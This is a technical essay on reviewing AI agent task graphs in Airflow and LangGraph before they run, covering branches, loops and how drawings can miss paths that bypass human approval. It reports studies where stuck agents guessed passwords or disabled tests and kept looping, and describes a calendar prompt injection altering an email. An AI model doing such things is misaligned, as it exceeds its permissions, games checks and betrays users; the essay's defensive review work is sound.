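# Loops, conditional branches and dynamic fan-out in task graphs, and what review before the run can bound

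## What a reviewer learns from a fixed task graph, and what changes when the graph is not fixed

A task graph describes a piece of work as a set of steps, called nodes, and arrows between them, called edges, which show which step may follow which. Engineers use task graphs to run data pipelines and software builds, and more recently to organise AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) takes actions such as searching files or sending email. Because the graph exists before the work starts, a person or a checking program can inspect it and decide whether the run should go ahead. How useful that review is depends on how closely the run will follow the graph.

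Many agents have no such graph. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, sorted 70 open-source agent projects by their main pattern of execution and found that 42 use an "agent loop", in which the model reads the record of everything so far, picks one action, reads the result and picks again. In such a loop, the rule that tests come after code changes exists only in the text the model is reading. Nobody can check it in advance, and nothing stops the model from running the steps in the wrong order. A task graph represents the rule as an arrow between tasks, which software can enforce.

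### A three-step pipeline

*Pythonic Dags with the TaskFlow API*, a tutorial for Apache Airflow, an open-source system that schedules and runs workflows, builds a small example pipeline with three nodes. *Extract* reads a list of customer orders, *transform* adds up their values, and *load* prints the total, which a real pipeline would save somewhere. One edge runs from extract to transform and another from transform to load. The programmer doesn't declare these edges. Each step is an ordinary Python function, and Airflow infers an edge wherever the code passes one function's result to another.

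No chain of arrows in this pipeline leads back to its own start, so the pipeline is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every arrow points one way, and "acyclic" means that there are no cycles. The nodes of a DAG can always be written in a line so that every arrow points forward, which is impossible for a graph with a cycle. Such a line is called a topological order. This pipeline has exactly one, but larger graphs usually have several because some steps do not depend on each other. Wei works through a ten-step bug fix in which an agent searches two parts of a program, reads a file from each and then analyses both. Either search may come first, or both may run at once, but the analysis has to wait for the two files. A reviewer can therefore tell from the graph which steps have a fixed order and which do not.

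Wei lists three guarantees that hold for any DAG whose structure stays fixed during the run. Until the work is done, some step is always ready to run, since no two steps can be waiting for each other. The number of nodes limits the number of steps, and there is a topological order, which the scheduler may refine but never violate. Wei's paper is a design proposal without experiments, but these guarantees follow from the definition of a DAG. They also mean that review before the run takes little computation. A program can look for cycles, for nodes that no path reaches and for dependencies that nothing can satisfy, and its findings stay true because the structure will not change.

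Such a check concerns the order that the graph enforces, which may be wrong. Suppose the author of the bug-fix graph forgets the arrow from one of the files to the analysis. The graph is still a valid DAG, but the analysis can start before anyone has read the file. In Wei's design, this mistake is found only during the run, when the output of the analysis fails a test of its content. An unnecessary arrow is never found, but its only effect is to slow the run.

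### What the fixed graph settles

For the three-step pipeline, a reviewer can predict every node in a successful run, which executes extract, transform and load once each. According to *Dags*, a page of Apache Airflow's documentation, a task by default runs only when every task it depends on has succeeded. If transform fails for good, load never starts, so an unsuccessful run covers only the first part of the same list. Airflow can also retry a failed task, up to a limit that the author sets in the graph. With two retries allowed per task, the reviewer doesn't know how many attempts there will be, but knows that each task makes at most three and the whole pipeline at most nine.

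A fixed graph shows a reviewer what will run only down to the level of nodes. An Airflow graph fixes how to run the tasks (their order, retries and time limits) but not what happens inside them. This hardly matters for a five-line function, which the reviewer can read, but it matters a great deal when the node is itself an agent. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) presents a system in which each node consists of a written brief, a list of the capabilities it may use, its dependencies, and the name of an agent program to carry it out, such as Claude Code or Codex. Before execution, the system checks that the graph is acyclic and within a set size, that every dependency points to an existing node, and that only permitted agent programs and capabilities appear. If a check fails, the system returns the errors to the planner, which can then revise the graph.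 These checks are sensible, but a graph can pass all of them and still consist of three nodes, each a long session with dozens of tool calls that the graph does not show.

A reviewer cannot tell from the structure of a fixed graph what values its tasks will receive. In the Airflow tutorial, the code for load refers to the total in transform's output, which does not exist until transform has run. A reviewer could still calculate that total, because the tutorial simulates its data with three orders typed into the code (301.27, 433.21 and 502.22, which add up to 1,236.70). If the orders came from a live database, the reviewer could not calculate the total before the run, even though the graph's structure would be the same.

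An outsider can also interfere with a run through its inputs, even when all its steps are fixed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that a user asks to send the day's schedule to the boss, John Doe. Before reading anything, the assistant commits to two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to John Doe's address. If somebody has planted an instruction to the model in a calendar entry (a prompt injection), it cannot add a third call, because the list of calls is already closed, but it can change the body of the email to anything. A reviewer of this plan therefore knows the email's recipient but not its body. Reviewers need to check the inputs field by field, because a graph can settle some fields of an action and leave others blank.

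Even one step ahead, the arguments of a tool call are much harder to predict than which tool will be called. *ActGuard* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, requires an agent to list the tools it might plausibly use next each time it acts, so that a later check can notice a surprising choice. It leaves out the arguments because they depend heavily on a result that has not come back yet.

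### Four questions to put to any graph

Everything so far comes down to four things that a reviewer would like to know before a run:

1. Which actions will happen?
2. In what order?
3. How many times each?
4. With what inputs?

A reviewer can get good answers from a fixed DAG about which actions can run, in what order and how many times, as long as the reviewer counts in nodes and allows for failures and retries. The reviewer can see only the inputs that the author has written into the graph as constants. This is the standard for judging every more flexible kind of graph.

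### Template, realized graph and trace

Separate terms make it easier to compare what a reviewer saw with what later happened. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for improving agent workflows, provides three such terms.

Before the run, a reviewer inspects the *template*, which is the graph as written. The survey's formal definition gives it five parts: the nodes, the edges, the settings of each node (prompts, tool descriptions, choice of model), a policy that decides what runs next, and the set of structural changes the system allows. A reviewer who looks only at the usual diagram of boxes and arrows sees just the nodes and edges.

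The *realized graph* is the structure that one run actually uses. It may be identical to the template, a part of it, or something the system assembled for that run.

The *trace* is the record of what happened when the realized graph ran. Yue and colleagues define it as a sequence of entries, each containing the system's state at that moment, the action taken, the result observed, and the tokens, time or money used. The trace includes failed tool calls and retries.

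Apache Airflow has long made a similar separation under other names. It creates a "Dag Run" each time a Dag runs, and within that run each task becomes a "Task Instance" with its own state. The order pipeline's template has three nodes, and the realized graph of any successful run has the same three. The trace of one run might show that extract failed once before succeeding, and that load printed a certain total.

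Yue and colleagues give two examples that differ more widely. One is a question-answering pipeline that runs a planner, a retriever, an executor and a verifier in a fixed sequence. Its realized graph is usually the whole pipeline, or occasionally a single branch if the author included one. The other is a system that designs a new team of agents for every query. Each query produces a different realized graph, and the only thing that stays the same between runs may be a set of permitted operations or a policy for generating graphs. A reviewer can study something close to the actual run of the pipeline, but for the second system can study only the operations or policy used to build each graph.

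Yue and colleagues classify workflows by when their structure is decided, so they count a workflow as static if its template already contains all its possible behaviour, including loops and conditions. Their example is a rule to retry once if retrieval fails. This definition is reasonable for their purpose, since the run adds no new behaviour, but it is less useful to a reviewer, who still cannot tell from the template whether the retry will happen. Even when the template is fixed, the realized graph can vary from run to run, and the realized graph determines what gets done.

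### Four ways a graph stops being fixed

The realized graph can differ from a fixed list of steps in four ways. The mildest is a conditional branch, where code or a model picks one of several listed paths during the run. Another is a loop, where an arrow leads back to an earlier node and the steps in between run again until some condition holds. A third is dynamic fan-out, where the number of copies of a step is set during the run. In an example from Apache Airflow's *Dynamic Task Mapping*, one task lists the files that have arrived in a storage folder, and Airflow makes a copy of the next task for each file. The most far-reaching is new structure, where a model generates nodes and edges for each request or edits them during the run. The survey by Yue and colleagues grades systems by how much of this they permit.

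Of loops, conditional branches and dynamic fan-out, only loops necessarily break the definition of a DAG. A graph with branches and fan-out can be acyclic and still leave a reviewer unsure which tasks will run or how many copies there will be, so "acyclic" does not mean "fixed". The spelling in Airflow's documentation may reflect the same distinction. It now uses "Dag" as an ordinary word, on the grounds that the meaning has moved well beyond the mathematical structure.

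### The invoice agent

One example will serve from here on. A company has an agent that pays its suppliers' invoices, and its graph looks like this:

```
START → fetch → check (one copy per invoice) → route
route → request_info → check
route → approve → pay → confirm → END
route → END
confirm → pay (after a failed payment)
```

The graph has nine nodes and eleven arrows. START and END are markers that do no work, like those in LangGraph, an agent library from the company LangChain. START passes in the user's input and shows which node runs first, and END shows where a path stops.

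*Fetch* collects the new invoices. The run then makes one copy of *check* for each invoice, and each copy examines its invoice, for instance against the original order. *Route* reads the results and picks one of three paths. If information is missing, the run goes to *request_info*, which asks for it, and then returns to *check*. If there is nothing to pay, the run ends. If a batch is ready for payment, the run goes to *approve*, where it stops until a person approves the batch. *Pay* then makes a single call that pays the whole batch. *Confirm* finds out whether the payment went through. If it did, the run ends, and if it failed, the run goes back to *pay*.

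The graph therefore contains choices at route and confirm, two places where steps repeat, and one node that can run as multiple copies, but no step that writes new structure.

A reviewer can answer the four questions less fully from this drawing than from the order pipeline. The drawing lists every step that can occur, and none of them issues a refund or changes a supplier's bank details. It does not show which steps will occur, since a run that goes from route straight to END pays nobody. It shows only part of the order. A person's approval comes before the first payment, but a request for information may or may not come before the approval. The reviewer cannot tell how many steps will run, because the number of checks depends on how many invoices have arrived and neither of the arrows that lead back has a limit. The drawing also contains no amounts, suppliers or account numbers.

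## Conditional branches: who chooses the path, and whether the drawing shows every path

Three arrows leave *route* in the drawing of the invoice agent. A reviewer still needs to know what determines which arrow the run follows, and whether the run could take a path the drawing leaves out. Both depend on how the programmer wrote the branch.

### A conditional edge in LangGraph

An ordinary edge in LangGraph always leads from one node to the next. A conditional edge is an arrow that the run follows only if a function, the *router*, chooses it. For the invoice agent, the router could look like this:

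```
def choose_path(state):
    if state["missing_info"]:
        return "request_info"
    if state["ready_to_pay"]:
        return "approve"
    return END

graph.add_conditional_edges("route", choose_path,
                            ["request_info", "approve", END])
```

The last statement attaches the router to the route node and lists the places it may lead.

During a run, the route node finishes its work and returns its changes to the *state*, the shared record that nodes read and update. LangGraph then calls the router, which reads the state with those changes and returns a name such as "approve". LangGraph looks up the name in the programmer's list and triggers the matching node, which runs in the next *super-step*, a round of execution in which all the triggered nodes run in parallel.

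A router can also return several names, and all of those nodes then run in the next super-step. The three arrows leaving route therefore also allow request_info and approve to run together. A person would then be approving a batch while the agent was still asking for information about it. The router above can't cause this because it returns one name at a time, but a reviewer has to read the code to know that.

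The drawing has no box for the router. LangChain describes edges as ordinary functions that can call an LLM or run other code, so a careless programmer could write a router that sends an email. A reviewer who read only the nodes would miss that action.

### Nodes that choose their own successor

LangGraph also lets a node both update the state and pick the next node by returning a Command object, which has one field for the update and another, `goto`, for the destination. LangChain's *How to combine control flow and state updates with Command* builds an example with three nodes, A, B and C. Node A picks a letter at random, stores it in the state and goes to B or C depending on the letter. The programmer writes only one edge, from START to A.

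According to LangChain's *Command*, `goto` can name any node in the graph, or several. A node inside a subgraph (a graph that serves as one node of a larger graph) can also jump to a node in the larger graph. Tools can return a Command too, so the path may be chosen inside a tool that an agent calls partway through a node.

LangChain advises programmers to keep routing in edges unless they need something more, such as a step that both updates the state and chooses the path. This also helps reviewers, because a router is usually a short function that only chooses the path, whereas finding every `goto` requires reading whole nodes and the tools they call.

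### Branches in Airflow

In Airflow, the programmer declares every branch in advance as ordinary tasks and edges. A branch task returns the name of the task to follow, and Airflow marks the alternatives as skipped. In an example from Astronomer, a company that sells hosted Airflow, a function picks one of four branches at random. In the run shown, it picked branch_b, so Airflow ran the two tasks in that branch and skipped the other branches.

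Branches usually meet again in a later task, and mistakes can happen there. Airflow's default rule runs a task only if every task directly before it succeeded, and a skipped task does not count as a success. The task where four branches meet would therefore never run, because Airflow always skips three of them. The programmer fixes this by changing the task's *trigger rule*, the setting that decides which outcomes of earlier tasks let it start. Astronomer's example uses `none_failed_min_one_success`, which runs the task if no earlier task failed and at least one succeeded.

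Trigger rules can undo a branch. Suppose the company moves the part of the invoice agent from route to pay into Airflow, with route as the branch task and approve as the only task directly before pay. Whether pay runs without an approval depends on its trigger rule. Applying the definitions that Astronomer gives produces these outcomes:

| Trigger rule on pay | Route chose another branch, so Airflow skipped approve | Approve failed |
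|---|---|---|
| `all_success` (the default) | pay does not run | pay does not run |
| `none_failed_min_one_success` | pay does not run | pay does not run |
| `none_failed` | pay runs | pay does not run |
| `one_done` | pay does not run | pay runs |
| `always` | pay runs | pay runs |

The arrows are the same in all five rows. Under `none_failed`, the agent pays a batch that nobody has approved, because that rule treats a skipped task the same as a successful one. This surprises Airflow users. In a comment on a bug report, shahar1 explained that a task's trigger rule can override the branch task's skip and called this expected behaviour, but agreed that Airflow should clarify or perhaps revise it.

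Nested branches need the stricter rule for the same reason. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.example_dags.example_nested_branch_dag* gives `none_failed_min_one_success` to the tasks where branches meet, so that Airflow skips them whenever it skips the branch task they belong to. With plain `none_failed`, the inner meeting point would run even though none of the tasks leading into it had run.

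### Rules, data and models as choosers

What a reviewer can predict about a branch depends on what does the choosing, in Airflow as much as in LangGraph.

A fixed rule written in code is the easiest chooser to review. In a LangGraph tutorial, Krish Naik sorts support tickets with such a rule. If a ticket contains "win a prize", the run ends. If it contains "charge", it goes to billing, and every other ticket goes to technical support. A reviewer doesn't know which tickets will arrive but can work out the path for any ticket and find the rule's mistakes before the run. For instance, a ticket about how to charge a phone would go to billing.

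A router may only read a choice that was made elsewhere. If its code is the single line `return state["next_step"]`, the reviewer learns almost nothing from reading it, because whatever wrote that field chose the path. In LangGraph, a node can write to any field of the state, including fields outside the input it declares, so the reviewer has to search every node to find the one that sets `next_step`. If that node takes the value from a supplier's document, the supplier can choose the path.

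When a model chooses the path, the reviewer can read the prompt, the list of permitted answers and the name of the model, but cannot work out from them what the model will answer for a given invoice. The list blocks any answer outside it, because that answer matches no destination, but it does not block a wrong answer that is on the list. The reviewer therefore needs test results on similar cases, and the error rate has to be low if the workflow has many choices. If a model chooses correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make ten choices in a row correctly in about 60% of runs. At 99% per choice, the figure is about 90%.

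A router's code does not always show whether a fixed rule or a model chooses the path. LangGraph's ready-made router `tools_condition` goes to the tools node if the model's last message contains a tool call and otherwise ends the run. The code is a fixed rule, but the model's output determines the path. A reviewer therefore has to trace the value a router tests back to its source.

### Where the drawing and the run differ

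LangChain recommends drawing the finished graph to review its structure. LangGraph can produce this drawing automatically, but what it draws depends on how the programmer declared the branches:

| How the programmer wrote the branch | What LangGraph draws | Where the run can go |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional edge with a list or map of destinations | Arrows to those destinations | Those destinations; another name causes an error |
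| Conditional edge with no map and no type hint | Arrows to every node | Any node the router names |
| Command with destinations in the return annotation | Arrows to the annotated destinations | Any node, annotated or not |
| Command with no annotation | No arrows | Any node |
| Command and an ordinary edge from the same node | Both, if annotated | Always along the ordinary edge, and also wherever `goto` points |

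The first two rows concern conditional edges, where the drawing is reliable but can be unhelpful. LangChain's *add_conditional_edges* warns that without a map or type hints, the drawing assumes the edge could lead to any node. If the invoice agent's programmer leaves out the list, LangGraph draws an arrow from route straight to pay, bypassing approval. That arrow is accurate because the router could then return "pay".

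When a conditional branch has a map, LangGraph enforces the paths it draws, with two exceptions. *langgraph api 流程总结*, hotttao's notes in Chinese, reproduces the source code as it stood in late 2025. The code looks up each name that the router returns and raises an error if the map doesn't contain it. In *KeyError*, a post on LangChain's forum, bharatipatil2308 shows such an error from a run that stopped because the lookup failed for END. The first exception is that the code treats an empty map as no map, so `{}` permits every destination instead of none. The second is that the code skips the lookup for Send objects, which LangGraph uses to create copies of a step, so a router can send a copy to a node that the map omits.

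For Command, LangGraph uses the return annotation only to draw arrows. A return annotation is a note in the code about what type of value a function returns, and Python does not enforce it. In the source that hotttao reproduces, LangGraph passes the annotated destinations along as descriptive information, and the function that carries out `goto` never reads them. If the programmer annotates approve with pay and END, but one line in the node sends urgent batches back to fetch, the run will go to fetch even though the drawing has no arrow there from approve.

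Reviewers often look for arrows that should not exist, so it matters whether the drawing shows every path. A drawing that includes everything that can happen, and possibly some things that cannot, is an *over-approximation*. If an over-approximation has no arrow from route to pay, the run cannot go directly from route to pay. A drawing of a graph that uses Command may leave out paths that exist, so a missing arrow does not rule out a path until someone has compared the annotations with the code. A type checker, a program that compares annotations with code before anything runs, can do part of this comparison because LangChain defines `goto` in terms of the type named in the annotation.

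Missing arrows also turn up in ordinary use. In *Visualizing graph when using Command object without edges*, Isuru described a workflow that ran well but appeared in LangGraph's viewer as disconnected nodes. One reply suggested adding conditional edges just for the drawing, assuming Command would override them. This would send the run to an extra node, because LangGraph calls a conditional edge's router every time the node finishes, whatever the node returns. Another reply correctly suggested listing the destinations in the annotation. However, the forum post *About resolving bugfix issue on github* reports that LangGraph does not properly draw an annotation written as a union of two lists, although Python's typing rules treat it as equivalent to a single list.

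The case in the last row of the table can defeat an approval step. Suppose approve has an ordinary edge to pay. A programmer later changes approve to return a Command with `goto` set to END when the person refuses, but forgets to delete the old edge. The drawing shows arrows from approve to both pay and END, which looks correct. But when the person refuses, LangGraph still follows the ordinary edge and pays the invoices. A reply in the forum thread *Is Command on JS/TS langgraph?*, started by juansanuy, confirms that going to END does not cancel ordinary edges, because it only schedules nothing further. LangChain's *Graph API overview* tells programmers to use either ordinary edges or dynamic routing from a node, never both. A reviewer can check for this mistake by looking for ordinary edges out of every node that returns a Command.

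Some other frameworks leave less room for disagreement. Pydantic's graph library takes its edges from the return annotations, so the programmer writes no separate list of edges that could contradict them.

### Counting the paths

Even if the drawing is complete, a reviewer may be unable to consider every path through it. A workflow with ten two-way choices in sequence, where the branches of each choice meet again before the next, can be drawn with 40 arrows, 20 for the choices and 20 to rejoin the branches. It has 2^10, or 1,024, paths. An eleventh choice adds four arrows and doubles the number of paths to 2,048. If every router can also send the run down both branches at once, each choice has three outcomes, and ten choices produce 59,049 different realized graphs.

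A reviewer can answer many questions without going through the paths. To find out whether any step can issue a refund, the reviewer only needs to look at each of the 20 branches. The paths matter when a question concerns a combination of choices, such as whether a run can skip the credit check at the third choice and still reach the payment at the eighth. A program can answer some of these questions without listing the paths.

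Some of the 1,024 paths may be impossible. Suppose the second and ninth choices both test whether the batch is worth more than $10,000, and no step in between changes the amount. The two answers must then agree, so only 512 of the paths can happen, and a reviewer who reads both rules can rule out the rest. If a model makes either choice, the reviewer has to keep all 1,024, because the two answers could then differ for the same batch.

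## Loops: how graphs repeat steps, and when a loop can be read as a longer list

The workflow with ten two-way choices has 1,024 paths, which is a lot for a reviewer but still finite. A single arrow back to an earlier step can make the number of paths unlimited. The invoice agent has two such arrows, one from request_info to check and one from confirm to pay.

### Super-steps

LangGraph can run graphs with cycles because it decides which node runs next using a method from Pregel, Google's system for processing very large graphs such as the links between web pages. *Pregel* (Malewicz, Austern and colleagues, 2010) describes a computation as a sequence of rounds called supersteps. In each round, every active node runs a function that reads the messages sent to it in the previous round and can send messages that arrive in the next. A node with nothing left to do "votes to halt" and becomes inactive,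 but a new message makes it active again. The computation ends when every node is inactive and no message is in transit.

In one of their examples, four nodes hold the numbers 3, 6, 2 and 1 and have to find the largest. Each node first sends its number to its neighbours. After that, only a node that has just learned a larger number passes it on. By the third round all four nodes hold 6. Nothing changes in the fourth, so the computation stops.

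LangGraph uses nearly the same rule. According to LangChain, a node becomes active when it receives input on an incoming edge, and the run ends when all nodes are inactive with no messages left. LangGraph applies the nodes' changes to the state only at the end of a super-step, so nodes in the same super-step cannot read each other's changes. One run of the invoice agent might go like this:

| Super-step | Active node | Result |
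|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch | three invoices |
| 2 | check (three copies) | one invoice has no order number |
| 3 | route | the router returns "request_info" |
| 4 | request_info | the supplier sends the order number |
| 5 | check | nothing is missing |
| 6 | route | the router returns "approve" |
| 7 | approve | a person says yes |
| 8 | pay | the agent pays the batch |
| 9 | confirm | the payment went through, so the run ends |

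Check and route each ran in two super-steps. Repeating them needed no special feature, because the rule for activating a node does not depend on whether the node has run before. An older LangChain page describes adding cycles as LangGraph's main use.

### Repetition without loops in Airflow

In Airflow, an arrow means that one task must wait for another. If check waited for request_info and request_info waited for check, neither could start, so Airflow won't load a Dag that contains a cycle. In LangGraph, an arrow triggers the next node, so the nodes in a cycle can keep triggering each other forever.

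Airflow can repeat work in other ways, by retrying a failed task or by running the whole Dag again on a schedule. To move the invoice agent to Airflow, a programmer could merge pay and confirm into one task that fails when the payment fails, and allow it three retries. An invoice with missing information could wait for the next hourly run, which would check it again.

Each of these runs has a limit that a reviewer can work out from the Dag. However, nothing in the Dag limits how many times the agent checks the same invoice, because the schedule now repeats the check, and a schedule without an end date continues until somebody switches it off. A Dag can also loop by including a task that triggers another run of the same Dag, even though its graph shows no cycle.

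### Unrolling the invoice agent

If a loop has a limit, a reviewer can rewrite it as a longer graph with a separate copy of the steps for each repetition. Programmers call this loop unrolling. Suppose a run of the invoice agent may go through request_info at most three times and retry a payment at most three times. The unrolled graph is:

```
START → fetch → check1
check1 → route1 → request_info1 → check2
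check2 → route2 → request_info2 → check3
check3 → route3 → request_info3 → check4
check4 → route4
any route → approve → pay1 → confirm1
any route → END
confirm1 → pay2 → confirm2
confirm2 → pay3 → confirm3
confirm3 → pay4 → confirm4
any confirm → END
```

This graph has 21 working nodes and no arrow that leads back, so it is a DAG. Wei's guarantees for fixed DAGs therefore apply, including the limit of one step per node, so no run can take more than 21 steps, counting the parallel copies of check as one. The unrolled graph also shows that all four payments follow a single approval.

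A reviewer can also count the possible runs. Let *r* be the limit on requests for information and *s* the limit on payment retries. A run makes between 0 and *r* requests, which gives *r* + 1 possibilities. It then either ends without paying, which is one possibility, or pays and retries between 0 and *s* times, which gives *s* + 1 more. There are therefore (*r* + 1)(*s* + 2) different sequences of steps, or 20 when both limits are 3, assuming the router picks one path at a time. The longest sequence has 3*r* + 2*s* + 6 steps.

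If both limits are 100, there are 10,302 sequences and the longest has 506 steps. A reviewer can still reason about these runs, since each copy of a step has the same code and only the state differs. If either loop has no limit, there are infinitely many sequences and no longest one.

The number of possible sequences and the length of the longest one grow much faster if one loop contains another. Suppose a failed payment sends the run back to fetch instead of pay, so that every retry passes through the information loop again. If the limit of three requests resets after each failed payment, there are 680 possible sequences, and the longest has 60 steps. If the limit covers the whole run, there are 138, and the longest has 33. The arrows are the same in both cases, and the difference is whether the code resets the counter.

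### A counter, a test on data, or a model's judgement

A loop with no exit is easy to find. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows two nodes that point at each other, with no arrow leaving the pair. A run of this graph ends only when it reaches LangGraph's cap on super-steps and stops with an error. Most loops have an exit, and how much a reviewer knows about them depends on what triggers the exit.

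A working *counter* lets the reviewer put a limit on the number of attempts before the run. In LangGraph, the counter is usually a field in the state, and each field has a *reducer*, a rule for combining a new value with the old one. The default reducer replaces the old value. If confirm returns 1 after every attempt and the programmer has forgotten to specify a reducer that adds, the counter stays at 1 and the loop never reaches its limit. With a reducer that adds, a node that tries to reset the counter by returning 0 leaves it unchanged, so the next batch starts with its retries already used up. A reviewer who reads only the router, which tests for four attempts, would miss both mistakes.

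A reviewer can see from a *test on data* what would end the loop, but usually not whether that will happen. Confirm checks whether the payment went through. Suppose payments fail only when the bank's system is busy, with an independent 20% chance on each attempt. A batch then needs 1.25 attempts on average, and only 0.16% of batches need more than four. If the payment fails because a supplier has closed its account, the same code fails on every attempt and the loop never ends.

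Some tests on data do guarantee that a loop ends. In the Pregel example, a node's number can only rise and never exceed 6, so the nodes must eventually stop sending messages. The invoice agent's programmer could get a similar guarantee by requiring each pass through request_info to settle at least one missing item and add none. With five items missing, the loop could then repeat at most five times.

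If a loop ends only on a *model's judgement* that the work is done, a reviewer can't tell before the run how many times it could repeat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in the open-source project bisheng. Its code calls a model, adds the results of any web search the model requests to the conversation, and calls the model again for as long as it keeps requesting tools. Nothing forces the loop to end, and the conversation grows with every search.

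Real projects mix these conditions. *λ_A* (2026) analyzed 663 agent configurations from GitHub and found six ways of ending a loop, including a maximum number of iterations (in 86 configurations), a maximum number of conversation rounds, and a check for certain text in the model's output. *λ_A* treats all six as equivalent, which is reasonable for checking whether a loop has an exit. But a reviewer who wants to know how many times the loop can run needs a stated maximum, such as ten rounds, because a text check alone doesn't limit the number of repetitions. Some exits also don't appear in the configuration file because they are in the framework's own code.

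### What a program can work out about a loop

No program can correctly determine, for every graph, whether its loops end. Suppose a checker could correctly predict whether any program would finish. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop at once if it was "never finishes", so the checker would be wrong in both cases. This is the halting problem, and the result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

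Task graphs have the same problem because their nodes contain ordinary code. A graph with one node can run any program. Each time the node runs, it carries out the program's next instruction, and then the router returns END if the program has finished or sends the run back to the node if it hasn't. The graph ends exactly when the program does, so a checker that worked for every graph would also work for every program.

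This rules out a method that works for all loops, but not a proof about a particular one. A reviewer can prove that a loop with a working counter ends, and so can a checking program that is allowed to return "don't know" for some loops. The invoice agent has a more practical problem, because whether its payment loop ends depends on the bank, and analyzing the agent's code can't show what the bank will do.

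A program can always compute which steps the arrows allow a run to reach. It begins with START, adds every node that an arrow leads to from there, and repeats this from the new nodes until it finds nothing more. For the invoice agent it adds fetch, then check, then route, then request_info, approve and END together, then pay, and finally confirm. The procedure must finish because the graph has only nine nodes. A loop doesn't change the result, because repeating it only revisits nodes the program has already found. A reviewer can therefore be sure that no run of the invoice agent reaches a refund step, however many times it loops.

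This set is an over-approximation because the program follows every arrow, even one the router would never choose. Whether a run will reach pay is as undecidable as whether a loop ends. The result also holds only if the drawing contains every arrow, which is not guaranteed for a graph that uses Command.

Hou and colleagues built a scanner, IAL-Scan, that finds cycles that call models or tools or keep adding to the state, then checks whether a limit covers each one. A program is better at checking this than at deciding whether a loop ends. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count for the outer one. If the agent inside the check step may take at most ten turns, for example, the run can still return to that step any number of times. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit either.

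They ran it on 6,549 open-source agent projects. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, a language model reduced these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those by hand, in 47 projects. LangGraph projects accounted for 23 of the 68. The other six reports were false alarms, because there was a limit that the scanner could not trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations. In two repeat runs, the code analysis found the same 340 candidates, but the language model kept only 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed defects.

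These are defects in code, and the study did not observe any of the loops running out of control. The figure of 47 projects in 6,549 is a low estimate of how many have unlimited loops, partly because the scanner accepts a framework's default limit as a limit. A reviewer who looked only at the graph would miss some of the defects. An assistant published by NVIDIA keeps calling the model until it returns usable text, adding the message "Respond with a real output" after each failure. If a loop like this is inside a LangGraph node, the drawing shows one box, and the cap on super-steps counts all the repetitions as one super-step.

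### Agents that do not stop

Repetition is a common fault in agents that run in loops. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown in which repeated steps are the most common type, at 15.7%. Failing to recognise that the task is complete accounts for 12.4%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. But a repeated step is not always a mistake. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same paper found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

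A narrower definition picks out the harmful repetitions better. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as looping only if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Under this definition, asking the bank twice about a payment is not looping if the answer has changed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step once an agent takes the same action in the same state for the third time. On three sets of tasks set in simulated environments, it found:

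| Tasks | With repeated steps | Of these, failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44 of 134 | 30 |
| MapReader | 64 of 100 | 61 |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 |

Of the 159 runs with repeated steps, 24 succeeded, so a rule that stopped every run at its third identical step could have ended some of those 24 before they succeeded.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how long agents continue after they could have known they were stuck. They introduced faults into 102 software repair tasks that agents could solve. Some of these faults, such as making the source code read-only, could be fixed only with outside help. Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, for a total of 19,371 runs. For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what evidence would show that the agent was stuck.

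When a fault needed outside help, agents had enough evidence to stop after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the limit, although agents could end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified. The models differed a great deal, and neither GPT-5.6 model ever ran to the limit. Some agents also tried to get round the fault by guessing passwords or disabling tests, and every such attempt that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Extra repetitions in a loop without a good exit can therefore lead to worse actions as well as higher costs.

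Giving the agents a tool to ask a person for help cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also made a few agents give up too soon. In ten runs, the agent asked for help with a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and submitted no repair.

Agents can also recognize that a loop is making no progress and continue anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool and questions that need two facts to answer, then replaced the search results with unrelated paragraphs. When asked, the models judged 97–100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

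When the prompt stated a budget of eight actions, the smaller models tended to answer on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth, with no gain in success. A reviewer who raises a limit as a precaution may therefore only get longer runs. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked, but software that forced the agent to answer after five consecutive results it had judged useless was effective. The software rule still does not set a maximum number of steps, because one result judged useful restarts the count, so the loop also needs an overall limit.

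Other studies found that software around the model can end loops that the model does not. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetics software with an open model, a program detected repeated tool calls and prompted the model to write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two ran to the cap on calls. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) examined the opposite mistake, in which agents declare a task complete too early. A check that accepted completion only with recorded evidence allowed none of 66 unsupported early stops, while a controller built around a critic allowed 40 of 66. Liu's tasks were synthetic, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real work.

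All these remedies act only on the agent's own loop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found that the agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. If check started such a process, the process could keep running after the invoice agent reached END, and no limit on *r* or *s* would apply to it.

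## Dynamic fan-out: one node in the drawing, many tasks in the run

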